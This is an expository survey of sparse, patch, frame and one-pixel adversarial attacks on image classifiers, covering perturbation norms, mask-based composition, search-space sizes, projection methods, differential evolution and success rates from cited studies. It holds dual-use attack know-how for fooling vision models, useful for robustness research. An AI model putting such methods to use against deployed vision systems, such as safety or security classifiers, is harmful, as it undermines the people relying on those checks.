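# Sparse, patch and mask-based adversarial attacks on images

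## Sparse perturbations, masks and patches: the basic concepts

A sparse adversarial attack makes an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing only a few of its pixels. The attacker can give these pixels any colour. They can be scattered across the image, grouped in one block (a patch) or placed around the border (a frame). Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLGPA* that sparse attacks are worth studying because a real attacker can often alter only a small part of what the system receives.

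### Classifiers and adversarial images

To a classifier, an image is a grid of numbers. A grey image has one value per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these values to lie between 0 and 1. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is the standard test for many of these attacks. Its pictures are normally resized to 224 × 224, which gives 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values. CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten classes, has pictures of 32 × 32, or 1,024 pixels.

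The classifier returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The class with the highest score is the predicted label.

In its survey of attacks, *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) describes an adversarial image as one that a person still recognises correctly but the classifier gets wrong. The attacker starts from a clean image x, which the classifier labels correctly, and looks for an altered image x̃ within some limit on the change, called the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns x̃ any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class chosen beforehand. On ImageNet, 999 classes count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. A success rate (the share of attacked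 images for which the attack finds an adversarial image within the budget) therefore means little unless the attack's goal is stated.

The first attacks on deep image classifiers, from 2013 on, were dense, meaning they changed nearly every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Attacks that changed only a few pixels, and attacks that used items a person could print or wear, followed in 2016 and 2017.

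### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and trained parameters and can compute gradients, which predict how a slight change in each input value would affect the class scores. A score-based attacker has no gradients but can submit images and read the resulting class scores. Each submission is called a query. A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label. Mahmood and Rathbun also describe transfer attacks, in which the attacker trains a substitute model, uses full access to it to create adversarial images, and hopes they also fool the target model.

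An attacker who sees only labels, not scores, has a much harder time telling whether a small change helped. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) measures progress in untargeted attacks by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. The margin is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong. Suppose that changing one pixel lowers the margin from 2.1 to 1.9. A score-based attacker sees the drop and keeps the change, but a decision-based attacker sees the same correct label before and after, and learns almost nothing about whether the pixel helped.

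Decision-based sparse attacks therefore tend to start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, often a picture of another class, and restore its pixels to their clean values, group by group, for as long as the wrong label remains. For a targeted attack, the starting image must belong to the target class, as Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024) point out in *BRUSLEATTACK*. Score-based attacks do not need such an image.

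White-box attacks are not necessarily the strongest when changes are sparse, even though their users know the most about the model. A gradient predicts the effect of small changes, and turning a dark pixel white is a large change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the change in margin that the gradient predicted for adding a pixel with the change that actually occurred. On five ImageNet models, the correlation was close to zero, between −0.21 and 0.04, at the stage of the search that the experiment examined, so an attacker can't rely on the size of the predicted change. The same work found better uses for the gradient, such as choosing which pixels to drop again.

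### Four ways to measure a change

Write δ = x̃ − x for the change, one number per value in the image. Four sizes of δ recur in this literature:

- ℓ0 is the number of entries of δ that are not zero.
- ℓ1 is the sum of their absolute values.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, ordinary Euclidean distance.
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value among them.

ℓ0 is the odd one out. It is a count, as the definition in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) makes plain: the number of positions i at which x and x̃ differ. Doubling every change doubles the other three sizes and leaves ℓ0 where it was, so strictly speaking ℓ0 isn't a norm, though everyone calls it one. Dense attacks usually work under a limit on ℓ2 or ℓ∞, sparse ones under a limit on ℓ0, which is the budget k. Dividing the number of changed pixels by the number of all pixels gives the sparsity, and a lower value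 means fewer changed pixels.

For colour images, the "number" of changes is ambiguous because researchers count either pixels or colour channels. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three channels changes, and *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) follows the same convention. For other attacks, researchers count every channel value separately, a setting called feature space, as opposed to pixel space.

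Croce and colleagues warn that budgets counted in pixels and budgets counted in channel values are "not directly comparable". No single factor converts one into the other. Changing k channel values touches at most k pixels, so a budget of k pixels allows all of those changes and more. A budget of 3k channel values allows every change that a budget of k pixels allows, and more, because the attacker may spread the changes over up to 3k pixels.

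Measured error rates depend on whether the budget counts pixels or channel values. Croce and colleagues ran the same kind of search against two CIFAR-10 classifiers, first with a budget of 24 pixels and then with 24 channel values. On a classifier trained to withstand changes of limited ℓ1 size, the error rate under attack was 81.0% with 24 pixels and 38.3% with 24 channel values. On one trained against ℓ2 changes, the rates were 85.7% and 63.4%. A reader who took "k = 24" to mean the same thing in both attacks would badly misjudge how robust these classifiers are.

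The conversion is exact in one case, when an attack always replaces whole pixels. Zhou and colleagues, who count channel values, note that the number of changed values and the number of available values are then both three times the corresponding pixel counts, so the sparsity is the same. The conversion fails if an attack can alter a single channel. For example, changing one channel in each of fifty pixels of an ImageNet picture alters 0.03% of the values but 0.1% of the pixels.

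### The composition rule

One formula describes nearly all the attacks in this field. Take the clean image x, a second image x′ of the same size (the replacement image), and a binary mask m, a grid with one entry per pixel that is 1 where the attacker replaces the pixel and 0 where the pixel stays. Then

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ x′

where ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. Where m is 0 the second term vanishes and the clean pixel remains; where m is 1 the first term vanishes and the pixel of x′ takes its place. In a colour image one mask entry governs all three channels of its pixel. Vo and colleagues write the rule in this form, with the letter u for the mask.

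Here it is on a grey image of nine pixels, with two of them replaced:

| | Clean image x | Mask m | Replacement image x′ | Result x̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.4, 1.0 |
| Middle row | 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Bottom row | 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.0, 0.1 |

The top right pixel rises by 0.8 and the bottom middle one falls by 0.6. The other seven entries of δ are zero. So:

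- ℓ0 = 2
- ℓ1 = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4
- ℓ2 = √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1
- ℓ∞ = 0.8

The sparsity is 2/9, about 0.22, far higher than any real attack would need. A dense change that adds 0.03 to each of the nine pixels has an ℓ0 of 9, an ℓ1 of 0.27, an ℓ2 of 0.09 and an ℓ∞ of 0.03. It is much larger than the sparse change by ℓ0 but much smaller by the other three measures.

Several papers write the rule in the equivalent form x̃ = x + m ⊙ (x′ − x), which adds a masked perturbation to the clean image. Zhou and colleagues use this form, with an already adversarial image as x′ and a mask entry for each channel value that differs from the clean image. Setting an entry to 0 restores the clean value. Papers that add a freely chosen perturbation have to clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, but replacement needs no clipping because the pixels of x′ already lie in that range.

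The number of ones in the mask is an upper limit on ℓ0 in pixel space. The attack in *Fast LapSum* (2026), for example, selects exactly K pixels and learns their new colours, but the paper notes that the measured ℓ0 falls below K if a pixel's new colour equals its old one.

### Scattered pixels, patches and frames

The formula allows the ones in m to lie anywhere. Families of sparse attacks differ in how they restrict these positions. Croce and colleagues describe all of them with two variables, the set M of positions to change and the values Δ to insert there, and vary only what the attacker may do with M.

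| Kind of mask | Example on a 3 × 3 grid, row by row | What the attacker chooses about the mask | Example size on a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 001, 000, 010 | Any positions, up to k of them | 50 pixels (0.1%) |
| Square patch | 110, 110, 000 | Where the square goes | 20 × 20 = 400 pixels (0.8%) |
| Frame | 111, 101, 111 | Nothing; the width settles it | Width 2: 1,776 pixels (3.5%) |

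(Croce and colleagues print 1,176 for the frame of width 2. That looks like a slip, since 224² − 220² is 1,776, and the 2,652 that they give for width 3 agrees with the same calculation.)

A patch is a contiguous region, usually square, whose content the attacker sets freely. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Adversarial Patch* as a region that completely replaces part of the image, and used a mask so that it could take any shape. They also scaled and rotated the patch before inserting it. The composition rule still applies, with the mask set to one on every pixel the patch covers. Some attackers choose the position for each image, while others want a patch that works in any position.

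A frame is a border of fixed width whose content the attacker can choose freely. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (Żołna, Zając and colleagues, 2018) normally places the frame around the picture, which adds the frame's width on every side and leaves all the original pixels visible. Only the variant called "Occlude" lays the frame over the existing border, as the composition rule does. The placement matters most for thin frames. In tests on ResNet-50, a widely used network that labels 76.13% of the ImageNet validation pictures correctly, a one-pixel frame cut accuracy to 10.53% when placed outside the picture and to 43.78% when placed over the border. With a four-pixel frame, accuracy was near 0.1% for both placements.

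The mask can also be restricted in other ways. *XSPA* (2026) fixes it as two thin lines that form an X, and *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) builds it from narrow rotated rectangles.

A 20 × 20 patch is one arrangement of 400 pixels, so an attacker who can place 400 pixels anywhere can produce every image the patch attacker can, and many more. The same holds for a frame. At equal pixel count, a scattered attack is therefore at least as strong in principle as either, though an actual search may fail to find a successful perturbation even when one exists. The advantage of a patch is that someone can print it and stick it on an object, which is hard to do with 400 separate dots.

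### Visible, and still adversarial

Sparse perturbations are visible, unlike those in the adversarial images most people first encounter. The nine-pixel example had an ℓ2 size of 1. Spread evenly over a grey image of 224 × 224, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel by 1/224, little more than one step on the usual 256-level grey scale, which nobody would see. Concentrated in two pixels, it can change them by 0.8 and 0.6. An ℓ0 budget also gives the attacker no reason to keep changes small, because a changed pixel counts the same whether it changes slightly or goes from black to white. Croce and colleagues deliberately push the chosen pixels to the limits of the permitted range because they expect larger changes to produce an adversarial image sooner.

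Researchers count a visibly altered image as adversarial when a person can still recognize its content. Someone looking at a photograph of a bus with fifty garish dots on it still sees a bus, so a classifier that labels it "warplane" has made a mistake. Brown and colleagues question whether an attacker needs to hide anything. They argue that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that a person who did notice a patch might take it for art.

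However, the assumption that the content survives depends on the size of the budget, and it can fail. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) objects that a small total change concentrated on a few pixels might produce false adversarial images, whose correct class really has changed. This seems unlikely for fifty dots on a photograph with 50,176 pixels. It is more likely for a small handwritten digit, where a dozen pixels might close the gap in a stroke, or for a large patch that covers the only object in view. A frame is safer because it leaves the middle of the picture unchanged.

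## How the parametrisation sets the search space and the budget

An attacker can vary two parts of the composition rule, the mask m and the replacement image x′. A parametrisation fixes some aspects of these and leaves the rest to the search. This choice determines how many images the attacker can reach and affects the size of the change under each of the four measures.

### Counting the reachable images

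Take an image of 224 × 224, so N = 50,176 pixels, and a budget of k = 50. The number of ways to choose 50 positions is

C(50,176, 50) = (50,176 × 50,175 × … × 50,127) / 50!

The numerator is about 10^235.0 and 50! is about 10^64.5, so there are about 10^170.5 position sets. Masks with fewer than 50 ones add about 0.1% to this count.

The size of the search space is the number of position sets times the number of ways to colour each set. CornerSearch, the score-based attack in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, tries only the eight corners of the colour cube, where each channel is 0 or 1 (black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow). Sparse-RS uses the same eight colours. For 50 pixels, that gives 8^50, or about 10^45.2, colourings. With all 8-bit colours, each of the 150 channel values has 256 levels, which gives 256^150, or about 10^361.2. If the colours come from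 a fixed x′, each pixel has only one possible new colour, so colour doesn't enlarge the search space.

| What the attacker controls | Position sets | Colourings of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scattered pixels, colours from a fixed x′ | 10^170.5 | 1 | 10^170.5 |
| 50 scattered pixels, corner colours | 10^170.5 | 10^45.2 | 10^215.7 |
| 50 scattered pixels, any 8-bit colour | 10^170.5 | 10^361.2 | 10^531.8 |
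| 20 × 20 patch, any 8-bit colour | 42,025 | 10^2,889.9 | 10^2,894.5 |
| 400 scattered pixels, any 8-bit colour | 10^1,010.7 | 10^2,889.9 | 10^3,900.6 |
| Frame of width 2, any 8-bit colour | 1 | 10^12,831.1 | 10^12,831.1 |

(The totals count combinations of positions and colours. A few combinations give the same image, when a new colour happens to equal the old one, but on a photograph this hardly moves the exponents.)

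A 20 × 20 patch on a 224 × 224 image has only 205² = 42,025 possible positions, because its top left corner can sit in 224 − 20 + 1 = 205 rows and 205 columns. Nearly all of the patch attacker's options come from the choice of colours. If x′ were fixed, a patch attacker could try all 42,025 placements, and a frame attacker would have only one image to try. A search over the mask alone therefore suits scattered pixels, while patch and frame attacks have to search over content.

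Fixing the colours makes the search space of BruSLeAttack smaller than that of Sparse-RS by a factor of 8 for one pixel and 8^50 for 50 pixels. Vo and colleagues call it "eight times smaller", which matches only the one-pixel case.

The difficulty of an attack depends on how common adversarial images are among the candidates and whether the model's scores guide the search towards them. A large number of candidates does not by itself make an attack hard, because allowing more colours adds adversarial images as well as useless ones. The frame has by far the largest count in the table, yet frames four pixels wide reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to about 0.1%.

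### What a fixed replacement image does

With x′ fixed, each channel value in the result is either the clean value or the replacement value. Every reachable image is therefore a corner of a box that has one axis per channel value and x and x′ at opposite corners. In colour images, the masks can't reach every corner, because one mask entry switches all three channels of a pixel together. If x and x′ differ in every value, the box has 2^150,528 corners and the masks reach 2^50,176 of them. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduced SparseEvo, which searches exactly this set of reachable images. Each candidate is a string of 50,176 zeros and ones, and the colours come from the starting image.

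The size of the change also becomes simple. For a finite p of at least 1, give pixel i the weight

w_i = Σ_c |x′_ic − x_ic|^p

where c runs over the three channels. A mask entry is 0 or 1, so raising it to the power p leaves it unchanged, and

‖x̃ − x‖_p^p = Σ_i m_i w_i

The attacker can compute all the weights before sending any queries. Removing pixel j from the mask subtracts w_j from the sum, and w_j is never negative, so the ℓp size cannot grow. The same holds for ℓ0, where the weight is 1 if the two images differ at that pixel and 0 otherwise. For ℓ∞, the sum becomes a maximum over the masked pixels, which removing a pixel cannot increase.

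In the nine-pixel example from the previous section, two pixels change, by 0.8 and 0.6. Restoring the pixel that changed by 0.6 reduces ℓ0 from 2 to 1, ℓ1 from 1.4 to 0.8 and ℓ2 from 1 to 0.8, while ℓ∞ stays at 0.8. An attacker who starts from x′ and only restores pixels never increases any of these measures. If the attacker can also choose new colours, lowering one measure may raise another, because the attacker may restore one pixel and change another more to compensate.

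The guarantee holds only when one mask contains the other. In the same nine-pixel grid, replacing the right-hand pixel of the middle row changes it from 0.9 to 0, an ℓ2 size of 0.9. Replacing the top left and bottom left pixels instead changes them by 0.5 and 0.2, an ℓ2 size of only 0.54. The two-pixel mask is therefore smaller by ℓ2 but larger by ℓ0. SparseEvo ranks its masks by ℓ2 distance, so a better-ranked mask does not necessarily replace fewer pixels.

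Some attacks let mask entries take values between 0 and 1, so the search space includes the inside of the box. If every entry equals the same fraction t, the rule becomes x̃ = (1 − t)x + t x′, a straight blend of the two images that lies on the diagonal of the box. A blend at t = 0.1 and a binary mask that replaces a random tenth of the pixels both move x, on average, a tenth of the full ℓ1 distance between x and x′. In ℓ2, the blend moves x a tenth of the full distance, while the binary mask moves it about √0.1, or 32%, of that distance. The blend changes every pixel at which the two images differ, and the mask changes only about a tenth of them.

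The price of all this simplicity is that the sparsest adversarial image may lie outside the box. Suppose a grey image has three pixels, all at 0.5, and the classifier's margin is

0.4 − δ₁ − 0.5δ₂ − 0.5δ₃

Turning the first pixel white lowers the margin by 0.5, to −0.1, so one pixel is enough. If x′ is instead fixed at (0, 1, 1), the first pixel can only turn black, which raises the margin, and the attacker must change both other pixels to reach −0.1. If x′ = (0, 0, 0), no mask works. A search over masks can be equivalent to a search over images only for the images the masks can produce, though Vo and colleagues describe theirs as "the equivalent alternative".

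In a large image the loss may be small. If every pixel had one ideal corner colour, a random corner-coloured x′ would have that colour at an average of one pixel in eight, or 6,272 of 50,176. An attacker who needs 50 useful pixels would have plenty to choose from, although they are unlikely to include all of the best 50.

### The same budget in different norms

Changing 50 pixels by the full range in all three channels changes 150 values by 1 each, so the ℓ2 size is √150 ≈ 12.2. A dense change of 8/255, a common ℓ∞ limit, in all 150,528 values also has an ℓ2 size of (8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2. The two perturbed images are therefore almost equally far from the clean image in Euclidean distance.

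| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | Values changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels, full range | 150 | 150 | 12.2 | 1 |
| 20 × 20 patch, full range | 1,200 | 1,200 | 34.6 | 1 |
| Frame of width 2, full range | 5,328 | 5,328 | 73.0 | 1 |
| Every pixel, by 8/255 | 150,528 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.031 |

The dense change is more than thirty times as large as the 50-pixel change in ℓ1 norm, and about thirty times smaller in ℓ∞ norm. The full-range rows are upper limits. A mid-grey pixel can change by only 0.5 in each channel, so changing 50 such pixels gives at most half the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms shown.

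When s values all change by the same amount a, the ℓ1 norm is sa and the ℓ2 norm is a√s. The square of their ratio, ℓ1 over ℓ2, is s, the number of changed values. Two studies discussed below use this ratio because it still gives a sensible count when the changes are unequal and many are tiny.

### Why the literature calls the problem NP-hard

Papers on sparse attacks often say that minimising ℓ0 is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every instance of it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. A method is fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

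The citations give little support for the hardness claim. Both papers by Vo and colleagues cite two earlier attack papers. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) asserts the hardness without a proof or a reference. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) cites work on sparse approximation, on least squares with an ℓ0 penalty and on convex optimisation with an ℓ0 penalty, none of which deals with trained networks. *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems* (Kanzow and Weiß, 2025) states more carefully that minimising a quadratic function plus an ℓ0 penalty is NP-hard, citing a 2019 proof by Nguyen and co-authors.

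How hard it is to find the sparsest attack depends heavily on the type of function, and for a linear classifier it is easy. For each rival class, the attacker computes the most that recolouring each pixel could lower the margin, sorts the pixels by that amount, and changes them in descending order until the margin turns negative.

The claim is still right for networks in general, where fixing the colours doesn't remove the hardness. If the clean image is all black and the replacement image all white, each mask gives a string of zeros and ones. A few network units can compute AND, OR and NOT, so a network of modest size can evaluate any logical formula on that string and change its label exactly when the formula is true. Deciding whether any mask changes the label then means deciding whether the formula can be true, which is the standard example of a hard problem in this family.

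This applies to the worst case, with networks built to be difficult and budgets that grow with the image, so we can infer little from it about one photograph and one trained classifier. With a budget of one pixel and eight colours, an attacker can try all 8 × 50,176 = 401,408 possibilities, and CornerSearch begins by doing so. Trying every two-pixel change would require about 81 billion trials, so CornerSearch instead ranks the single-pixel changes by their effect and then samples combinations of them, favouring those near the top of the list.

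In practice, no attack in common use is guaranteed to find the smallest number of pixels that fools a classifier, so the number it reports is only an upper limit on that minimum. Dong and colleagues ran three white-box attacks on ImageNet and allowed each up to 50 pixels of any colour. Their own attack, GreedyFool, fooled the classifier on 67.2% of images, PGD₀ on 61.1% and SparseFool on 38.1%. GreedyFool needed a median of 27 pixels and SparseFool 80.5, so SparseFool alone would have made the network look about three times as robust as GreedyFool did.

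### Penalties, budgets and the k largest changes

An attacker can also add a penalty ρ for each changed pixel instead of setting a limit, and minimise the loss plus ρ times ℓ0. Kanzow and Weiß point out that any solution of the penalised problem also solves the budgeted one for the number of changes it uses, but that some solutions of the budgeted problem don't solve the penalised one for any ρ. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 10 with no change, 9 with one pixel changed and 0 with two. The penalised totals are then 10, 9 + ρ and 2ρ. Changing one pixel beats changing none only if ρ is below 1, and beats changing two only if ρ is above 9, so it is never the best choice under a penalty.

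White-box attacks with a fixed budget often take a gradient step that changes every pixel, then project the result onto the nearest image within the budget. The set of images that differ from the clean image in at most k pixels is not convex, but the nearest one is easy to find. If we ignore the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, the projection keeps the k largest changes and undoes the rest, because returning a pixel to its clean value adds the square of its change to the squared distance.

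With the range restored, *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* gives the exact rule. Let y be the proposed image and z the same image clipped to the valid range. The gain from keeping pixel i is

φ_i = Σ_c (y_ic − x_ic)² − Σ_c (y_ic − z_ic)²

and the projection keeps the k pixels with the largest positive gains, at their clipped values. Clipping can reverse the order. A grey pixel that is already white and that the gradient step pushes to 1.9 has a gain of 0.81 − 0.81 = 0, since it has nowhere to go. One that moves from 0.5 to 0.9 has a gain of 0.16, so it wins the place despite its smaller proposed change.

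The projection is exact, but it selects pixels by the size of their change, not by their effect on the classifier. It keeps a change of 0.9 in a pixel that barely affects the margin over a change of 0.3 in one that affects it strongly. Pixels chosen early also tend to stay chosen. Suppose the k chosen pixels have each moved by 0.8 and one gradient step moves any other pixel by at most 0.1. The projection then resets every other pixel to its clean value after each step, however useful that pixel might have become after eight steps.

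Kanzow and Weiß measured something similar on the first 100 training images of MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pictures of handwritten digits. They compared a method that resets every change below a threshold to zero with two versions of a method that turns ℓ0 into a smoother penalty. Thresholding changed about 17 pixels on average, the better penalty version about 11, and the other about 29, so avoiding the threshold does not guarantee a sparser result. Thresholding was also by far the fastest of the three.

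Dong and colleagues criticise PGD₀, which pairs gradient steps with the exact projection, because the user must fix the number of pixels in advance and the attack changes all of them even if fewer would do. Their attack, GreedyFool, uses the gradient to add pixels until the label changes, then tries to drop the ones it changed least. The difference in success rate between the two was modest for untargeted attacks but larger for targeted ones. With 200 pixels, GreedyFool reached the chosen class on 15.5% of images and PGD₀ on 5.6%.

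### How the norm shapes a perturbation

Many attackers limit ℓ1 instead of ℓ0, which is much easier to optimise and still tends to give sparse results. A linear approximation shows why the results tend to be sparse. Suppose the gradient is g = (2, 1, 1), and the attacker needs a change r with g · r = 1. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0.5, 0, 0), which changes only the most sensitive value. The smallest by ℓ2 is (1/3, 1/6, 1/6), in proportion to the gradient, and the smallest by ℓ∞ is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4).

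Pixel values must stay within a valid range, and this limit matters more when an attack concentrates its changes on fewer pixels. Modas and colleagues tried an ℓ1 attack that ignored the range. It fooled VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network, on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, fewer than twenty in a 224 × 224 image. After they clipped the perturbed images to valid colours, the success rate fell to 13%. SparseFool avoids this problem by pushing the most sensitive value to its limit and then moving to the next one.

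The ℓp norms with p between 1 and 2 form a continuum between ℓ1 and ℓ2. For any p above 1, the best perturbation for a fixed gradient changes each value in proportion to |g_i|^(1/(p−1)), apart from range limits. A value with half the largest gradient gets half the largest change at p = 2, a quarter at p = 1.5 and about a tenth at p = 1.3. At p = 1.01 the exponent is 100 and the value barely changes. Perturbations should therefore become steadily sparser as p approaches 1.

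Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested ℓp norms on nine networks and four image datasets, with p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and an extra run at 1.01. They chose the budget separately for each p, network and dataset so that accuracy under attack fell to a third of its normal value. A fixed budget would not have allowed a fair comparison, since a perturbation size of 5 means something different in each norm.

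They measured sparsity in two ways that, unlike ℓ0, account for the size of each change. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, is near 1 when a few values hold most of the change. If s of n values change equally and the rest do not change, the index is 1 − s/n. The Hoyer measure rescales the ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2 so that 0 means equal changes everywhere and 1 means a single changed value. For 50 fully changed pixels in a 224 × 224 image, the Gini index is 0.999 and the Hoyer measure is 0.971. They used three further measures for smoothness, for instance how little blurring changes the perturbation.

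Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p grew but peaked near p = 1.3, and this peak was the overall maximum on adversarially trained networks (networks trained on attacked images). Duhme and colleagues looked for the p that maximised the lowest of the five rescaled measures. This p was around 1.3 for convolutional networks and mostly between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers, and they recommend the range from 1.3 to 1.5.

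A middle value predictably won, because the rule rewards a compromise between one quantity that rises and another that falls. The sparsity peak is harder to interpret. The researchers used a Frank-Wolfe method called AFW everywhere except at p = 1, where they had to use ℓ1-APGD. They give this switch as the main reason that sparsity does not keep rising towards p = 1. It can explain a jump between 1 and 1.01, but not a dip between 1.01 and 1.3, where all the runs used AFW. Perhaps AFW searches less well at low p and so needs a larger budget to do the same damage.

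The paper is also inconsistent about which algorithm gives sparser perturbations when p is near 1. According to one sentence it is ℓ1-APGD, but according to the pixel counts and the rest of the discussion it is AFW for most models. In either case, sparsity depends on the algorithm as well as the norm. An ℓ1 budget also doesn't guarantee a small ℓ0 norm. With p near 1, attacks changed a large share of the pixels on vision transformers and almost the whole image on adversarially trained models.

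### How much concentration an attack needs

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) keeps the ℓ1 budget and adds a cap c on the change to any single value. Its main ImageNet budget is 20. Without a cap, an attacker could use the whole budget on 20 values, fewer than seven pixels' worth. With a cap of 4/255, using the whole budget takes at least 1,275 values.

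They enforced the cap after every step of the attack by moving to the nearest perturbation that satisfied the budget, the cap and the valid range at once. For example, if the proposed changes to a black image are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and the ℓ1 budget is 1, the ordinary ℓ1 projection subtracts 0.2 from each change and gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With a cap of 0.4, the joint projection gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which still uses the whole budget. Clipping the finished ℓ1 result at 0.4 would give 0.4, 0.3 and 0 and leave 0.3 of the budget unused.

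The experiment tested three ℓ1 attacks (APGD-ℓ1, SLIDE and FMN-ℓ1) on six ordinarily trained models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, making 18 combinations, each with caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. In all 18, the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate was 32/255 or lower.

| Model and attack | Success without cap | Tightest cap chosen | Success with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
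| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, APGD-ℓ1 | 96.04% | 16/255 | 92.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, SLIDE | 90.80% | 32/255 | 88.60% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, APGD-ℓ1 | 89.03% | 4/255 | 84.99% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16, APGD-ℓ1 | 63.50% | 4/255 | 67.25% |

Across the 18 combinations, the median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest single change shrank by 80%. The effective number of changed values (the squared ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2) nearly tripled.

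To check whether the capped attacks had simply used less of their budget, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with the same ℓ1 size. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the uncapped APGD-ℓ1 perturbations had a median of 215 effective values and the capped ones 1,770, so the cap had spread out the change. Capping during the search also worked much better than clipping afterwards, with FMN-ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 succeeding about 92% of the time when capped during the search and 3.8% when its finished perturbations were clipped.

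In the table's vision transformer (ViT-B/16) row, the search did worse without the cap than with it. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search evidently missed attacks that existed. This also means that "97% of its success" compares each attack with its own imperfect result. Repeated runs on ResNet-50 support this reading, since going from one run to five cut the advantage of a loose 64/255 cap from 4 percentage points to 2.

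Results varied more across adversarially trained models. On one trained against ℓ1 attacks, APGD-ℓ1 kept 95% of its success with a cap of 32/255. On two trained against ℓ∞ attacks, APGD-ℓ1 fell short of 95% under every cap, but SLIDE reached it with a cap of 4/255 on one of them. The APGD-ℓ1 result could be explained if ℓ∞ training mainly makes a model resistant to small, widespread changes, so that concentrated changes still work, but the SLIDE result doesn't fit that explanation.

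None of this carries over directly to an ℓ0 budget, because spreading a change over more pixels uses more of the budget. When Dong and colleagues capped the change to each pixel at 100/255, the median number of pixels GreedyFool changed on ImageNet rose from 27 to 41. With a cap of 10/255, it rose to 222.5.

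## The one-pixel attack: searching over positions and colours

Changing a single pixel is sometimes enough to fool a classifier if the pixel's colour can change by any amount. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched for such pixels with a score-based attack, using only the network's class probabilities. They describe each changed pixel by two coordinates and three colour values (red, green and blue), so an attack on k pixels is a list of 5k numbers. The coordinates determine which mask entry is 1, and the colour values specify the replacement image at that position.

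Changing a single pixel of a CIFAR-10 image can produce about 17 billion different images, because the image has 1,024 positions and each can take 16.8 million 8-bit colours.

### Differential evolution

Su and colleagues search this space with differential evolution, an algorithm that improves a population of candidates over many generations. They start with 400 random candidates, drawing the coordinates uniformly across the image and the colour values from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey.

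In each generation the algorithm creates 400 new candidates, called children. For each child it picks three members a, b and c of the population at random and computes

child = a + 0.5 × (b − c)

Suppose a = (10, 12, 200, 40, 90), b = (14, 8, 250, 60, 30) and c = (6, 20, 150, 100, 10), with the coordinates first. Half the difference between b and c is (4, −6, 50, −20, 10), so the child is (14, 6, 250, 20, 100), a red pixel at position (14, 6). (The paper prints a plus sign between b and c. That must be a slip, since it would double the average coordinates and colour values in every generation. The standard formula has a minus.)

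The attacker then compares each child with one existing candidate. To test the child, the attacker inserts its pixel into the clean image, submits the result and reads the class probabilities, which uses one query. A targeted attack keeps whichever of the two gives the target class the higher probability. The untargeted attack on ImageNet keeps the one that gives the true class the lower probability.

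A child can replace only the candidate it is compared with, so one good candidate cannot immediately take over the population. The steps are long while the candidates are scattered, because b − c is large, and they shorten as the candidates cluster around a promising pixel.

The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the target class's probability passes 50% on CIFAR-10 or the true class's probability falls below 5% on ImageNet. A full run takes about 40,000 queries, and a targeted attacker needs a separate run for each target class.

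### How often one pixel was enough

| Images | Network | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | AllConv | 19.82% | 68.71% |
| | Network in Network | 23.15% | 72.85% |
| | VGG-16 | 17.09% | 63.53% |
| CIFAR-10, original test set | AllConv | 3.56% | 22.60% |
| | Network in Network | 4.93% | 35.20% |
| | VGG-16 | 6.00% | 31.40% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | not tested | 16.04% |

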